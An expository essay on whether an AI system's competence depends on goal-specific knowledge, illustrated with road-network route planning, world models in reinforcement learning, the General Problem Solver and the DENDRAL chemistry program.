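# Does competence depend on goal-specific knowledge? Lessons from the fall of general problem solvers

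## What it means for competence to depend on a goal

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long disagreed about where a program's skill comes from. In the late 1950s some hoped to build a single program that could pursue any goal, and the best-known attempt was the General Problem Solver of 1957. Programs with extensive knowledge of one field, such as organic chemistry, later overtook it. This history can seem to support two lessons. The usual one is that skill needs a great deal of knowledge. A stronger one is that skill is tied to the particular goals a system's makers built or trained it for, so a new goal requires rebuilding much of it.

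The difference matters to anyone who wants to set or correct an AI system's goals. If skill is tied to goals, correcting a capable system may ruin much of what made it useful, which gives its owners a reason to delay. If skill carries over to new goals, the system is easier both to correct and to hijack. The orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on which final goals it could have, also becomes easier to defend.

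### Goal, domain and competence

A goal is the outcome that people ask or train a system to bring about, such as winning a game or identifying a compound. A domain is the subject matter the system works in, such as chess, organic chemistry, or the streets of a town. The same domain can have many goals. For example, a chess program might play to win, to lose, or to give a beginner an instructive game, all under the same rules. Competence is how well and how efficiently a system reaches a goal, measured by its results rather than its inner workings.

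*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines domain, goal and competence mathematically. A domain is a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. Nothing in the domain marks one outcome as better than another. A goal is a condition on the course of events, such as eventually reaching a certain state or reaching several states in a given order. The paper measures competence by a failure rate, δ. For every goal in some large set, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. This measure leaves out the resources a method uses, such as time, but they have to be counted here because a slow method and a fast one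 can have the same success rate.

Domain knowledge is knowledge of how a domain works, and it can be used for more than one goal in that domain. Goal-specific knowledge is stored in a form that helps with one goal but is of little use for another in the same domain. The form matters because the same facts can often be stored either way.

### A town with 1,000 junctions

Suppose a navigation program has to guide drivers around a town with 1,000 junctions and 1,500 two-way streets. The program could use a street map with 1,500 entries, each listing the two junctions that a street connects and the time it takes to drive. The map is equally useful for every destination, but it does not show which way to turn at a junction. The program must search for that, which means trying possible sequences of moves until it finds one that reaches the goal.

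The number of possibilities in a search can grow very quickly, a problem called combinatorial explosion. If an average of three streets meet at each junction on a road map, a driver who never doubles back has about two ways onward. There are then about a million possible routes twenty junctions ahead, and about a trillion forty junctions ahead. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method, avoids examining every route. It starts at the point of departure and repeatedly takes the nearest junction, by driving time, that it has not yet dealt with. It checks whether going through that junction gives a quicker way to each of its neighbours, and it stops when it comes to the destination. Because it keeps only the best time found for each junction, it never handles more than 1,000 junctions on a map that has 1,000. Chess has far too many positions to list, so a program needs further knowledge to decide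 what to ignore.

The alternative is a table of next turns. A table for the railway station has 999 entries, one for each other junction, and each entry gives the street to take, so the program no longer has to search. But if the driver wants the hospital instead, the table is useless, because every entry leads to the station. Tables for every destination would need 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 entries, 666 times as many as the map.

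*Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (Bast, Delling and colleagues, 2015) compares real versions of these designs on the road network of Western Europe, which has 18 million junctions. The figures for the full table are estimates, because the table would need more than a petabyte of working memory.

| Design | Storage (GiB) | Preparation | Average time per query | If drivers want the shortest route, not the fastest |
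|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map and plain search | 0.4 | none | 2.2 seconds | swap in street lengths |
| Map with precomputed shortcuts | 0.4 | 5 minutes | 0.11 milliseconds | rebuild the shortcuts |
| Map with customisable shortcuts | 0.9 | 1 hour | 1.65 milliseconds | about 0.4 seconds of updating |
| Full table of answers | 1.2 million | 145.5 hours | 0.00006 milliseconds | recompute everything |

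The top and bottom rows show the expected trade-off between a compact, slow, general design and a very large, fast one. The trade-off still appears in *Optimized Customizable Route Planning in Large Road Networks with Batch Processing* (2026), which reports that plain search takes up to several seconds per query on large networks and describes storing answers as using more space to gain speed.

The second row, which covers shortcuts, is more surprising. A shortcut is a single link that stands in for a longer stretch of good route. With shortcuts, the program answers about 20,000 times faster than plain search for every destination, using about the same space. So stored knowledge can make a system much faster without tying it to one destination.

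However, the shortcuts encode the fastest routes, and a driver who wants the shortest route has a different goal. When Bast and colleagues switched from time to distance, building the shortcuts took 12 minutes instead of 2 on a 12-core machine, and queries took about eight times as long. The customisable design avoids most of this slowdown by separating what depends only on the layout of the roads from what depends on how travel along them is measured, such as by time or distance. Knowledge can therefore be general with respect to one change of goal and specific with respect to another, so calling it "goal-specific" means little without saying which change is meant.

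### Three claims that are easy to run together

People who say that competence depends on goal-specific knowledge may be making any of three claims:

1. High competence needs a great deal of specific knowledge.
2. That knowledge is specific to the goal, and not merely to the domain.
3. Nobody can reuse it cheaply when the goal changes.

Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) made the classic case for the need for knowledge in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*. Their Knowledge Principle holds that a system performs at a high level primarily because of "the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear", meaning the concepts, facts, methods and rules of thumb "about its domain of endeavor". They reason that many searches take a lot of work, while keeping what a search has found takes little. They add that only a small part of such knowledge can be generalised across domains without losing most of its power.

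All of this concerns domains, and it leaves open whether the knowledge that lets a program identify a compound would also help it plan how to make one. Yet Lenat and Feigenbaum later credit most of a system's power to "specific task-related expertise", and they estimate that 50 to 1,000 if-then rules are enough for competence at many useful tasks. This shift from "domain" to "task" is easy to make when a program does only one job in its domain, because counting the rules doesn't show which of them would also help with another job.

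Chandrasekaran (1989) argued in *Task-Structures, Knowledge Acquisition and Learning* that the form of the knowledge a system needs, and its strategy for using it, both depend on the task. Diagnosis often calls for a hierarchy of possible malfunctions. The program starts at the top and checks the evidence for each broad kind of fault. When it rules one out, it also drops all the more specific faults beneath it. Design calls for outline plans and ways of filling them in. On this view, an engineer would have to write down the same knowledge of an engine differently for a program that repairs engines and a program that designs them. But the fault-hierarchy method also works for things other than engines, so what is specific to a goal may still be quite general across domains.

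Knowledge that is specific to a goal may still be easy to replace. The station table is entirely goal-specific, but in the European figures, computing the full set of answers for each of 18 million starting points takes 145.5 hours in total, or about 0.03 seconds per starting point. A program that has kept its map can make a new table almost at once, while a program that has only the old table needs somebody to survey the streets. Chandrasekaran describes a similar relation in diagnosis. A rule may link certain observations to a certain malfunction, and a model of how the machine works can justify the rule by showing how the malfunction produces those observations. If the builders keep the model, they can derive rules for other purposes from it. Turning general knowledge into quick special-purpose rules is called compiling it, and the work needed for a new goal depends heavily on whether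 anyone kept the general knowledge.

So evidence that competence needs knowledge does not by itself support the other two claims. In the typical experiment, researchers give a program more knowledge and find that it does better at the same goal. They would see the same result whether the added knowledge resembled the map or the station table. To tell which it resembles, they have to keep the knowledge fixed and change the goal.

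### The same distinction in systems that learn

Many newer systems acquire their knowledge through training. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the agent to collect as much reward as possible over time. The reward defines the goal. A policy is a rule, often a trained neural network, that maps each situation to an action. A value function estimates how much future reward the agent can expect from a situation under one goal. A world model predicts the results of actions, whatever the goal.

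In the town example, the station table is a policy, the list of driving times to the station serves as a value function (shorter times are better), and the map is a world model. If the goal changes from the station to the hospital, the policy and value function no longer apply, but the world model still does. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also apply "world model" to video generators and learned simulators, and that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment.

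Trained networks seldom come with these parts neatly labelled, and an agent whose designers gave it no world model may have one anyway. Richens and colleagues proved a result of this kind. Take an agent that can pursue any goal made up of as many as n steps in order, with failure rate δ. Its policy alone then determines the probability P of each transition in its environment to within

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

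For an event with a 50% chance of happening, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. The proof works by offering the agent either-or goals. The agent's choice shows which alternative is more likely to succeed, and enough of these choices give a close estimate of the event's probability. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, even an optimal policy reveals nothing useful about the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to environments that the agent sees only in part, and to less general agents.

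The town roughly illustrates why. The station table lists only 999 of the 1,500 streets and none of the driving times. The complete set of tables lists every street that lies on any quickest route, so a patient reader could redraw most of the map from it. Competence at many goals brings domain knowledge with it. The theorem does not guarantee that this knowledge is in a convenient form, or that the agent will use it when given a new kind of goal. It also does not guarantee that an agent trained on a single goal has such knowledge.

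Learning every goal at once also takes a lot of computing. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that receive their goal as an input. An agent sent to the station may pass the hospital on the way, but ordinary training uses the trip only to improve its performance at reaching the station. Learning about every goal from every step would waste less experience, but according to the paper, the obvious way of doing this usually takes too much computing. The paper proposes handling the goals jointly instead. The difficulty is similar to that of the 999,000 table entries.

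Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, which takes weeks or months and billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In post-training, they train it further to follow instructions or complete tasks, using either chosen examples or reinforcement learning. Users of AI agents built on these models then often state their goals in ordinary language. "Goal" can therefore mean either what the training rewarded or what a user asks for, and one can change without the other.

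### Changing the goal and keeping the rest

Retargeting means giving an existing system a new goal while changing as little else as possible. It is the most direct test of whether competence depends on the goal. The test must record what stayed fixed, how the goal changed, how much competence survived, and what somebody had to add. If the new goal is the hospital, only the station table's lookup procedure survives, and somebody must supply 999 entries. The map and its search procedure survive intact and need only the name of the new destination.

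Real cases are harder to score, partly because some changes of goal are larger than others. Going from one destination to another is a small change, while going from directing traffic to deciding where the town should build a bridge is a large one. A program can also look more general than it is if nobody counts the weeks a programmer spent preparing it for each new problem. That work should be compared with the work of building a system for the new goal from scratch. A retargeted system may fail completely at first and still have kept most of what it needs, which shows in how little further training or knowledge it needs to recover.

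## The General Problem Solver and what each new task required

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on the General Problem Solver, or GPS, in 1957. Their previous program, the Logic Theorist, had proved theorems in propositional logic, but all its methods and knowledge were specific to that task (Laird and Rosenbloom, *In Pursuit of Mind*, 1992). They now wanted one system that could apply a few general methods to many tasks, roughly as people do. The three had recorded people thinking aloud over logic problems, and noticed that people tended to choose a step by how much closer it would bring them to the goal.

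Newell and his colleagues claimed less for the General Problem Solver (GPS) than its name suggests. In *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, Newell (1963) called its wide range an aspiration and described its organisation as "task independent in many respects". Near the end of his life, he wrote that GPS was the first program "to have pretensions to generality", because it kept its problem-solving machinery separate from the description of any particular task. That separation makes GPS a good first case, since a person can change the task description without changing the machinery.

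### Means-ends analysis

GPS represents a problem as a set of possible states and a set of operators, which are actions that turn one state into another. It solves the problem by finding a sequence of operators that leads from the starting state to the goal. It chooses the next operator by a procedure called means-ends analysis.

Laird and Rosenbloom illustrate the procedure with a traveller in Pittsburgh who wants to reach an office in Menlo Park, California. The traveller compares the current state with the goal and identifies the main difference, a distance of more than 2,000 miles. The traveller then looks this difference up in a table of connections, which lists the operators that may reduce each kind of difference. For a long distance, the table lists a commercial flight. But the traveller is not at an airport and has no ticket, so the operator does not apply yet. Meeting its conditions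 becomes a subgoal, and the same procedure starts again on the shorter distance to the airport.

The program has three types of goal: to transform one object into another, to reduce a difference between two objects, and to apply an operator to an object. A transform goal leads to a reduce goal for the first difference that GPS finds. The reduce goal leads to an apply goal for an operator from the table. If the operator does not fit, GPS sets a further goal of removing whatever prevents its use. To avoid an endless series of subgoals, GPS can use a ranking of the differences by difficulty to reject a subgoal that looks no easier than the goal it serves.

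### A logic problem, goal by goal

Newell worked through a short example in which GPS has to turn R·(¬P⊃Q) into (Q∨P)·R. The letters stand for statements, and the symbols ·, ∨, ⊃ and ¬ mean "and", "or", "if … then" and "not". The first expression reads "R, and if not P then Q", and the second reads "Q or P, and R". They are logically equivalent, but GPS may convert one into the other only with the rewriting rules on its list. Here it needs rule 1, which swaps the two sides of an "and" or an "or", and rule 6, which turns A⊃B into ¬A∨B.

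| Goal | What GPS has to do | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transform R·(¬P⊃Q) into (Q∨P)·R | R turns out to be on the wrong side |
| 2 | Reduce this difference in position | The table of connections gives rule 1 |
| 3 | Apply rule 1 to the whole expression | Result: (¬P⊃Q)·R |
| 4 | Transform (¬P⊃Q)·R into (Q∨P)·R | The left part has ⊃ where the target has ∨ |
| 5 | Reduce this difference in connective | The table gives rule 6 |
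| 6 | Apply rule 6 to the left part | Result: (P∨Q)·R |
| 7 | Transform (P∨Q)·R into (Q∨P)·R | P and Q are in the wrong order |
| 8 | Reduce this difference in position | The table gives rule 1 |
| 9 | Apply rule 1 to the left part | Result: (Q∨P)·R |
| 10 | Transform (Q∨P)·R into (Q∨P)·R | The two are identical, so the problem is solved |

Applied strictly, Rule 6 gives ¬¬P∨Q at goal 6, and a separate routine cancels the double negation. Before trying goal 5, GPS checks whether the new difference is easier than the one it has just dealt with. The new difference passes because GPS ranks a mismatch inside one part of the expression as easier than a mismatch in the whole.

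Every operator in this run worked the first time. *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* shows part of another trace with the same target, in which GPS needs sixteen goals. It first tries rule 5 on the left part, finds that the expression does not fit, and sets a subgoal of changing the expression until it does. It rejects that subgoal as "No easier than Goal 6" and then tries rule 6. In Newell's run, a filter helps prevent such detours by discarding rules with the wrong main connective.

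The cycle of comparing, looking up and applying is completely general. But the run was short mostly because of information about logic: which differences to look for, which rules to try for each, which mismatches count as minor, and which rules to discard without trying them.

### What people had to supply

Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed five things that GPS needs before it can start on a problem:

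1. a description of the solution, or a test that recognises it;
2. a set of terms for describing the starting state, the goal and the states in between;
3. operators, with the conditions under which each one applies;
4. differences, with tests that detect them;
5. a table of connections from differences to operators.

Only the first item is the goal. The other four describe the domain, or at least one way of looking at it, and the ranking of differences has to be added to them. Newell called this package a task environment. The version of GPS in his manual had two complete task environments, one for symbolic logic and one for a river-crossing puzzle called missionaries and cannibals. The general core used about 4,700 words of computer memory, the logic environment about 2,100 and the puzzle environment about 900. The core dealt only with abstract "objects" and "operators" and contained nothing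 about logic or river crossings.

Newell warned that adding a new environment still required "an intimate knowledge of the way GPS works", even though these sizes make it look easy. He illustrated this with trigonometric identities. The logic environment was a list of eighteen entries, and he thought eleven would be enough to get trigonometry started. Six of these, including the routine that compares two expressions, could come from existing parts of GPS, at least as a first attempt. The other five had to be new: the operators, the table of connections, the ranking of differences, and the routines for reading and printing expressions.

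Only some of this work was routine. The operator that simplified expressions, for example by turning x + x into 2x, had taken about 200 instructions in an earlier version of GPS. The program also had no standard way to do arithmetic with fractions. Its rules only handled expressions with a fixed number of parts, so it could use A(B + C) = AB + AC but not the same law for a sum of any length. Newell set that problem aside. He also expected a few conceptual errors to turn up after the programming was finished. Trigonometry was a favourable choice because it is so similar to logic, and he expected it to be much harder to find a description of chess or an unfamiliar puzzle that suited GPS at all.

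### Eleven tasks

The most thorough trial of the program's generality came from George Ernst and Newell, who set out to widen its range rather than to make it stronger at any one task. Ernst and Newell (1969), in *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving*, a book that grew out of a 1966 thesis, reported on eleven tasks:

- missionaries and cannibals;
- a similar river crossing by a father and two sons;
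- the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one;
- a monkey that has to reach some bananas;
- measuring out water with two jugs;
- a puzzle with three coins;
- symbolic integration;
- proving a theorem in predicate logic;
- parsing a sentence;
- continuing a series of letters;
- the bridges of Königsberg, which asks for a walk that crosses each of seven bridges exactly once.

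GPS solved all of them except the last, which has no solution, as Leonhard Euler had shown in the eighteenth century.

This is an impressive range for one program, but the problems were tiny. Three coins have only eight arrangements of heads and tails, and the four-disc Tower of Hanoi has 81. A modern computer could list every state of either puzzle in an instant. Ernst and Newell also had to write down the objects, the operators, the differences, the ranking of the differences and the table of connections for each task.

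The choice of differences could decide whether GPS succeeded. In a separate 1969 paper, Ernst worked out a set of conditions that guarantee success. The central condition is that the differences can be ranked from hardest to easiest so that the operators for removing an easier difference never bring back a harder one. GPS can then remove the hardest difference first and never has to return to it. In a table with differences as rows, operators as columns, and a mark wherever an operator affects a difference, this ranking leaves marks on only one side of the diagonal, so Ernst called such a table "triangular".

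The Tower of Hanoi fits this pattern well. The hardest difference to remove is having the largest disc on the wrong peg, then the second largest, and so on. Once the largest disc is in place, the player can move all the others without disturbing it. The ranking works for any target arrangement of the discs, so it is knowledge about the domain rather than about one goal. But it is also most of what anyone needs to know to solve the puzzle, and a person had worked it out in advance.

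### How much work the representation does

The missionaries and cannibals puzzle shows how much a good description can help in solving a problem. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two people. Wherever there are missionaries, the cannibals must not outnumber them. In *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions*, Amarel reformulated this puzzle five times, and each version was easier to solve than the one before. He cited GPS as an important example of a program that works from such formulations.

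The obvious description names each person and gives their location. Six people and a boat can be arranged on two banks in 2⁷ = 128 ways, even without counting who is sitting in the boat. Amarel first proved that the rule about safety in the boat is unnecessary, because the people in it are always safe if both banks are safe before and after the crossing. A program can therefore treat a crossing as a single step and ignore the loading and unloading.

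He then stopped tracking individuals, because the rules depend only on numbers. Three numbers describe a state: the missionaries on the left bank, the cannibals on the left bank, and 1 or 0 for whether the boat is there. With N missionaries and N cannibals this gives 2(N + 1)² states, or 32 in the standard puzzle, and only 20 of those keep the missionaries safe. The next improvement used a symmetry: a legal schedule of crossings is still legal when played backwards with the banks exchanged. A program therefore has to search only half as deep and can mirror the first half of the schedule to get the second.

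The largest gain came when Amarel plotted the number of missionaries on the left bank against the number of cannibals there and found that the safe states formed the letter Z. In these states, the missionaries are all on the left (the top stroke), all on the right (the bottom stroke), or equal in number to the cannibals on each bank (the diagonal). He then worked out fixed sequences of crossings, which he called macro-transitions, for moving along each stroke and from one stroke to the next. With these, a program needs to consider at most 5 + k states, where k is the boat's capacity, and it finds a solution with "practically no search", however large the groups are.

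In one of his examples, nine missionaries and one cannibal on the left bank have to change places with eight cannibals on the right, using a boat that holds four. The ordinary description of the problem has 200 states. With macro-transitions, which are ready-made sequences of crossings, there are at most nine. The best schedule combines three of these sequences and takes fifteen crossings.

The picture also explains why people find the original puzzle hard. At the sixth crossing, one missionary and one cannibal have to come back to keep the state on the diagonal of the Z. According to Amarel, people tend to overlook this move, the only one available, because it looks like a step backwards. If a person gave GPS "people still on the wrong bank" as its main difference, the table of connections would lead it to avoid the same crossing.

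Amarel's macro-transitions, an early example of compiled knowledge, can be reused for only some new goals. They work for any distribution of the cannibals at the start and finish, but they are all built to take the missionaries from left to right. A goal that leaves two missionaries behind would generally need different sequences or a return to planning single crossings. The precomputed shortcuts on the European road network similarly worked for every destination but only for one way of measuring a route.

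Amarel did all the reformulating himself. He thought programs of the time could already manage some of the earlier steps, such as replacing individuals with numbers. He left open how a program might discover a representation as useful as the Z, and whether the Z would help a machine as much as it helps people.

### A new goal in the same domain, and a new domain

GPS clearly passes the test of changing the goal and keeping the rest when the change is small. The setup sheet for a run had one place for the task environment and another for the problem. A user who wanted GPS to derive a different logical expression changed only the second. The operators, the differences and the table of connections carried over, because none of them referred to (Q∨P)·R. In the town example, they are much more like the street map than the table of turns to the station.

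GPS did not necessarily do equally well at every goal in a domain. Some expressions need much longer derivations than others, and a filter or ranking that suits one may be a poor guide to another. The goal also had to be a state that the program could try to reach. In the Königsberg bridge problem, for example, the useful result is that no walk crosses every bridge exactly once, and searching for such a walk is a poor way to establish that. Euler proved it by counting how many bridges meet at each piece of land, which requires a different kind of reasoning.

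GPS's core stayed the same in a new domain, but the program could do nothing there until somebody supplied a task environment. The University of Texas at Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, a short teaching summary, describes the aim as solving problems in a new area "given domain-specific knowledge about that area".

The puzzle environment was less than a fifth as long as the core, so reusing the core saved a good deal of programming compared with writing a new program. But length is a poor measure of the thought needed to choose the right differences. Simon accepted that much of the effort in problem solving goes into structuring the problem, and only a fraction into solving it afterwards.

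Critics went further and said that the real problem solving was over before GPS started. Simon repeated his and Newell's earlier answer that, if the critics were right, a person who faced several tasks from one environment would find only the first a problem, since the structure would already be there for the rest. This is a good answer, and it also distinguishes working out a structure, which people had to do once for each domain, from searching, which GPS had to do again for each goal.

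### Why the project ended

People often blame combinatorial explosion for the end of GPS, and the program did have little memory for search. Each goal used 100 to 150 words of memory, and the working space was at most 16,000 words, so GPS could hold about 100 to 160 goals, and fewer in practice because the expressions needed space too. When memory ran short, GPS moved older goals to auxiliary storage, and if that did not free enough space, the run stopped. More memory would have helped only up to a point. Simon noted in 1973 that automatic theorem provers still usually failed on difficult theorems because there was so much to search.

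Even on an infinitely fast computer, GPS would have needed a person to write the task environment. Laird and Rosenbloom count this among the program's weaknesses, and add that GPS never directly addressed how to find a suitable description.

Combinatorial explosion and the burden of representation can each occur without the other. The standard version of missionaries and cannibals is small enough for a computer to try everything, but somebody still has to describe the puzzle. In logic, GPS already had its description, but it would still have failed on a hard enough theorem. The two difficulties also make each other worse. Amarel's crudest formulation of missionaries and cannibals had far more states to search than his best one. Combinatorial explosion is a reason to give a program more knowledge about where to look, while the burden of representation means that moving a program to a new domain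 takes a lot of work. Neither difficulty shows that the knowledge has to be specific to one goal.

Newell and Simon's studies of people gave them a further reason to move on from GPS. They gave their subjects puzzles in which each letter stands for a digit, such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. Many of the subjects' choices seemed to come from separate pieces of knowledge that applied whenever the situation was right, and did not depend on comparing the current state with the goal. GPS had no natural place for such knowledge, and its subroutines tended to pursue one line ever more deeply without regard to the wider problem. From the mid-1960s, Newell and Simon turned to production systems, collections of if-then rules that each take effect when their conditions hold.

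Later planners such as STRIPS still used means-ends analysis, and Newell returned to general problem solving in the 1980s with a system called Soar. Other researchers concluded that a program has to give up generality to gain power. Two of them, Bruce Buchanan and Edward Feigenbaum, heard Newell lecture on production systems at Stanford in 1967 and later used if-then rules for the chemical knowledge in their program, DENDRAL.

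## DENDRAL and the case for specialised knowledge

DENDRAL was a program that worked out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory data. Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, wanted to study how scientists arrive at hypotheses, and in 1965 he told the geneticist Joshua Lederberg that he was looking for a suitable problem. Lederberg suggested this one, according to *DENDRAL* (1993), a retrospective by Lindsay, Buchanan and other members of the project. Lederberg was involved in NASA's search for life on Mars and wanted a way to identify compounds that were missing from catalogues on Earth.

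DENDRAL became a standard example of what specialised knowledge can do. But it also had some very general parts, and its builders reported how well those worked on their own, which allows a comparison of general and specialised methods within a single system.

### From a spectrum to a structure

A chemical formula gives the number of atoms of each element in a molecule, but not how they are joined. Different arrangements of the same atoms are called isomers, and their number grows quickly as atoms are added. Ten carbon atoms and 22 hydrogen atoms can form 75 different molecules. Adding a nitrogen atom and one more hydrogen raises the number to 1,238, and the corresponding formula with 20 carbons has more than 14 million isomers.

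Chemists often use a mass spectrometer to find out which isomer they have. The instrument fires electrons at a sample to break its molecules into fragments, then sorts the fragments by mass. This produces a mass spectrum, a chart whose peaks show how common fragments of each mass are. The spectrum is difficult to read because some bonds break more easily than others, fragments can break again or rearrange, and a single peak can have several causes.

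DENDRAL took a spectrum as its input and returned a structure, or a ranked list if several structures were plausible. Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg described its design in *On Generality and Problem Solving*, published in 1971. It had three main parts:

- The Structure Generator listed the possible structures for a formula, leaving out unstable ones. It contained nothing about mass spectrometry.
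- The Predictor contained a general theory of how molecules break up. It calculated the spectrum that a candidate structure should produce, so that the program could compare this with the real one.
- The Planner examined the real spectrum before the search began. It used rules about particular chemical families to limit what the Structure Generator could build.

The first two parts worked for every ring-free molecule. Together they formed a generate-and-test procedure, which proposes candidates and checks each one. But they were general only within chemistry. The method for listing every structure exactly once was specialised mathematics, and Lindsay and colleagues doubted that any general-purpose AI design of the early 1990s could have learned it in an obvious way.

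### What the general parts could do alone

The general parts did well on some amino acids. Threonine's formula allows 1,758 arrangements of its atoms. Rules about chemical stability reduced these to 238, a rough check against the spectrum reduced them to two, and the Predictor ranked the correct one first. Leucine, with about 10,000 possible arrangements, was harder. The same process left 288 candidates, and the correct one tied for second place.

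The rough check assumed that every bond in a molecule breaks, one at a time. For example, a cluster of two carbon, three hydrogen and two oxygen atoms has a mass of 59, so if the spectrum had no peak at 59, the program dropped every structure built from that cluster. The project's members mockingly called this assumption the "zero-order theory" of mass spectrometry. It is nearly true of amino acids, but it failed on more complex problems. Without a better way to limit the search, the Structure Generator produced too many candidates, and the Predictor took too long to test them.

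The program already had a better theory of fragmentation, in the Predictor. So the builders had the program call the Predictor whenever it needed to check a partly built structure. This failed for two reasons:

1. The Predictor was slow even on partial structures, and the program called it too often.
2. The theory was most informative about the ends of a molecule, but the Structure Generator started at the centre and worked outwards. By the time the theory could rule much out, most of the search was over.

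Feigenbaum and colleagues thought that extensive reprogramming could have fixed the second problem. The program had the chemical knowledge it needed, but failed because that knowledge was in a form that was slow to use and did not fit the order of the search.

The project also briefly tried something close to GPS's means-ends analysis. The idea was to compare a candidate's predicted spectrum with the real one and adjust the candidate to reduce the difference. Lindsay and colleagues report that they could not find suitable operators, because a very small change in a molecule can change its spectrum greatly.

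### Rules for one chemical family

The Planner's rules for ketones are an example of the specialised knowledge. A ketone has a carbon atom double-bonded to an oxygen atom, and this CO group has a mass of 28. Two other pieces are attached to the carbon atom. If their masses are a and b, the molecule's mass is M = a + b + 28.

A ketone tends to break on one side or the other of its CO group. The fragments without the group have masses a and b. The fragments that keep it have masses a + 28 and b + 28, which add up to M + 28, where M is the mass of the whole molecule. The Planner's rule for ketones therefore required two peaks, x₁ and x₂, with x₁ + x₂ = M + 28, and high peaks at x₁ − 28 and x₂ − 28. At least one of x₁ and x₂ also had to be high.

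In the ketone 3-hexanone, for instance, M is 100 and the two pieces have masses of 29 and 43. The rule matches peaks at 57 and 71, which add up to 128, and at 29 and 43. The program could then treat the CO group as a single unit and attach only pieces of the right mass. Using all its rules for ketones, the Planner reduced the 91 possible structures to the correct one.

Amines, whose key atom is nitrogen, were a bigger challenge. Nitrogen forms three bonds and oxygen only two, so a given number of carbon atoms can form many more amines than ketones. Simply extending the ketone methods did not work. The builders wrote a new Planner that checked the spectrum for 31 possible groups of atoms around the nitrogen. It could also use data from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a different laboratory technique, which often reveals how many methyl groups (CH₃) a molecule contains. These are three of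 the results:

| Amine | Possible structures | Left after the mass spectrum | Left after NMR data as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tri-n-pentyl (15 carbons) | 124,906 | 40 | 1 |
| Bis-2-ethylhexyl (16 carbons) | 321,988 | 2,340 | 24 |
| N,N-dimethyl-n-octadecyl (20 carbons) | 14,715,813 | 1,284,792 | 1 |

Most of the proportional reduction from more than 14 million structures to one came from extra data rather than specialised rules. The mass spectrum and the rules for reading it removed about ten in every eleven candidates, leaving more than a million. The NMR data narrowed those to one.

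The structure of this amine explains why. It has three methyl groups, two of them attached to the nitrogen atom. A branch in the carbon chain would add another methyl group, so a molecule with only one methyl group off the nitrogen must have a straight chain. If the NMR data show the number of methyl groups and which ones are on the nitrogen, only one structure fits the formula, even without the mass spectrum. Tri-n-pentyl amine is better evidence for the rules, because they reduced its candidate structures by a factor of about 3,000 without NMR.

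Feigenbaum and colleagues stressed the "extraordinary effect" of the NMR data themselves, and noted that human experts could do no better with the mass spectrum alone. They reported that DENDRAL took about half a second on an average amine problem, compared with a few minutes for a ketone or ether under the older method. They estimated that the specialised methods solved amine problems up to 30,000 times faster than the most general ones, but did not say how much of the speedup came from the rules and how much from the extra data.

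### Specialists on a switch

Results like these might suggest giving up on general problem solving. According to the "big switch hypothesis", the way to build a general system is to collect many specialists and switch to the right one for each problem. In the memo version of their paper, Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg (1970) say they first heard the phrase in a 1966 lecture by Newell.

DENDRAL's Planner first selected a chemical family, which could take a small search. If the user had not specified a family, the program guessed the key atom and tried the matching specialist routine. If none of that routine's groups of atoms fitted the spectrum, the program went back and guessed again.

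But Feigenbaum and colleagues argued for combining specialists with general methods. The specialists only narrowed the search, and the general parts then carried it out using the same representation of molecules. For unfamiliar molecules, the switch defaulted to the general parts alone. DENDRAL was an expert on a few families and "a novice, or worse" on most of chemistry, but it could attempt any problem within its range.

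Each new specialist took a lot of work at first, because a chemist and a member of the project had to work out the rules together, testing them on the computer as they went. The builders then wrote a program called the Planning Rule Generator to do much of this work. They chose the part of the fragmentation theory that described the strongest effects. The program listed every possible central group of atoms of the relevant size and used the theory to calculate which peaks each should produce. The results became the Planner's rules.

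The Planning Rule Generator produced the rules for amines, alcohols, ethers and two families of sulphur compounds. For one sulphur compound with fourteen carbon atoms, the rules reduced 38,322 possible structures to 153 with the mass spectrum, and to one with NMR data.

The Predictor applied the theory to one candidate at a time ("execute mode"), while the Planning Rule Generator turned the same theory into quick rules for a whole family ("compile mode"). Compiling is worthwhile if the same kind of problem comes up often, a point that Feigenbaum and colleagues took from Simon's work on how organisations develop routines.

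The amine rules were of little use for sulphur compounds, but because the builders had kept the theory, the program could produce new rules automatically. The Planning Rule Generator worked only for a broad class of ring-free compounds with a single key group, and the 1970 memo called it "useless" for all others. The builders thought they might have to write another generator for molecules with rings. They suggested that generality might lie in how a system acquires its specialities, rather than in the program that solves the problems.

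### What the rules were specific to

The goal is to identify a molecule, whether the sample is an amine or a sulphur compound. The Planner's rules were clearly specific to a chemical family, but it is less clear that they were specific to a goal.

The Planner's rules were written for reasoning in one direction, from peaks to structures. Lindsay and colleagues describe them as the "inverse" of predictive rules. A chemist who wants to know what spectrum a particular ketone will produce needs to reason from the structure to the peaks, which was the Predictor's job. That calculation is already slow, and it cannot simply be run backwards.

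The one-way rules saved time, but another method could sometimes do the same job. If the program already has the skeleton shared by a family of molecules, it can add the remaining atoms in various plausible ways, predict the data each version would produce, and compare the predictions with the real data. DENDRAL's later Planner worked roughly like this. Lindsay and colleagues concluded that storing knowledge in its predictive form is sometimes enough, although the inverse form may be faster or more precise.

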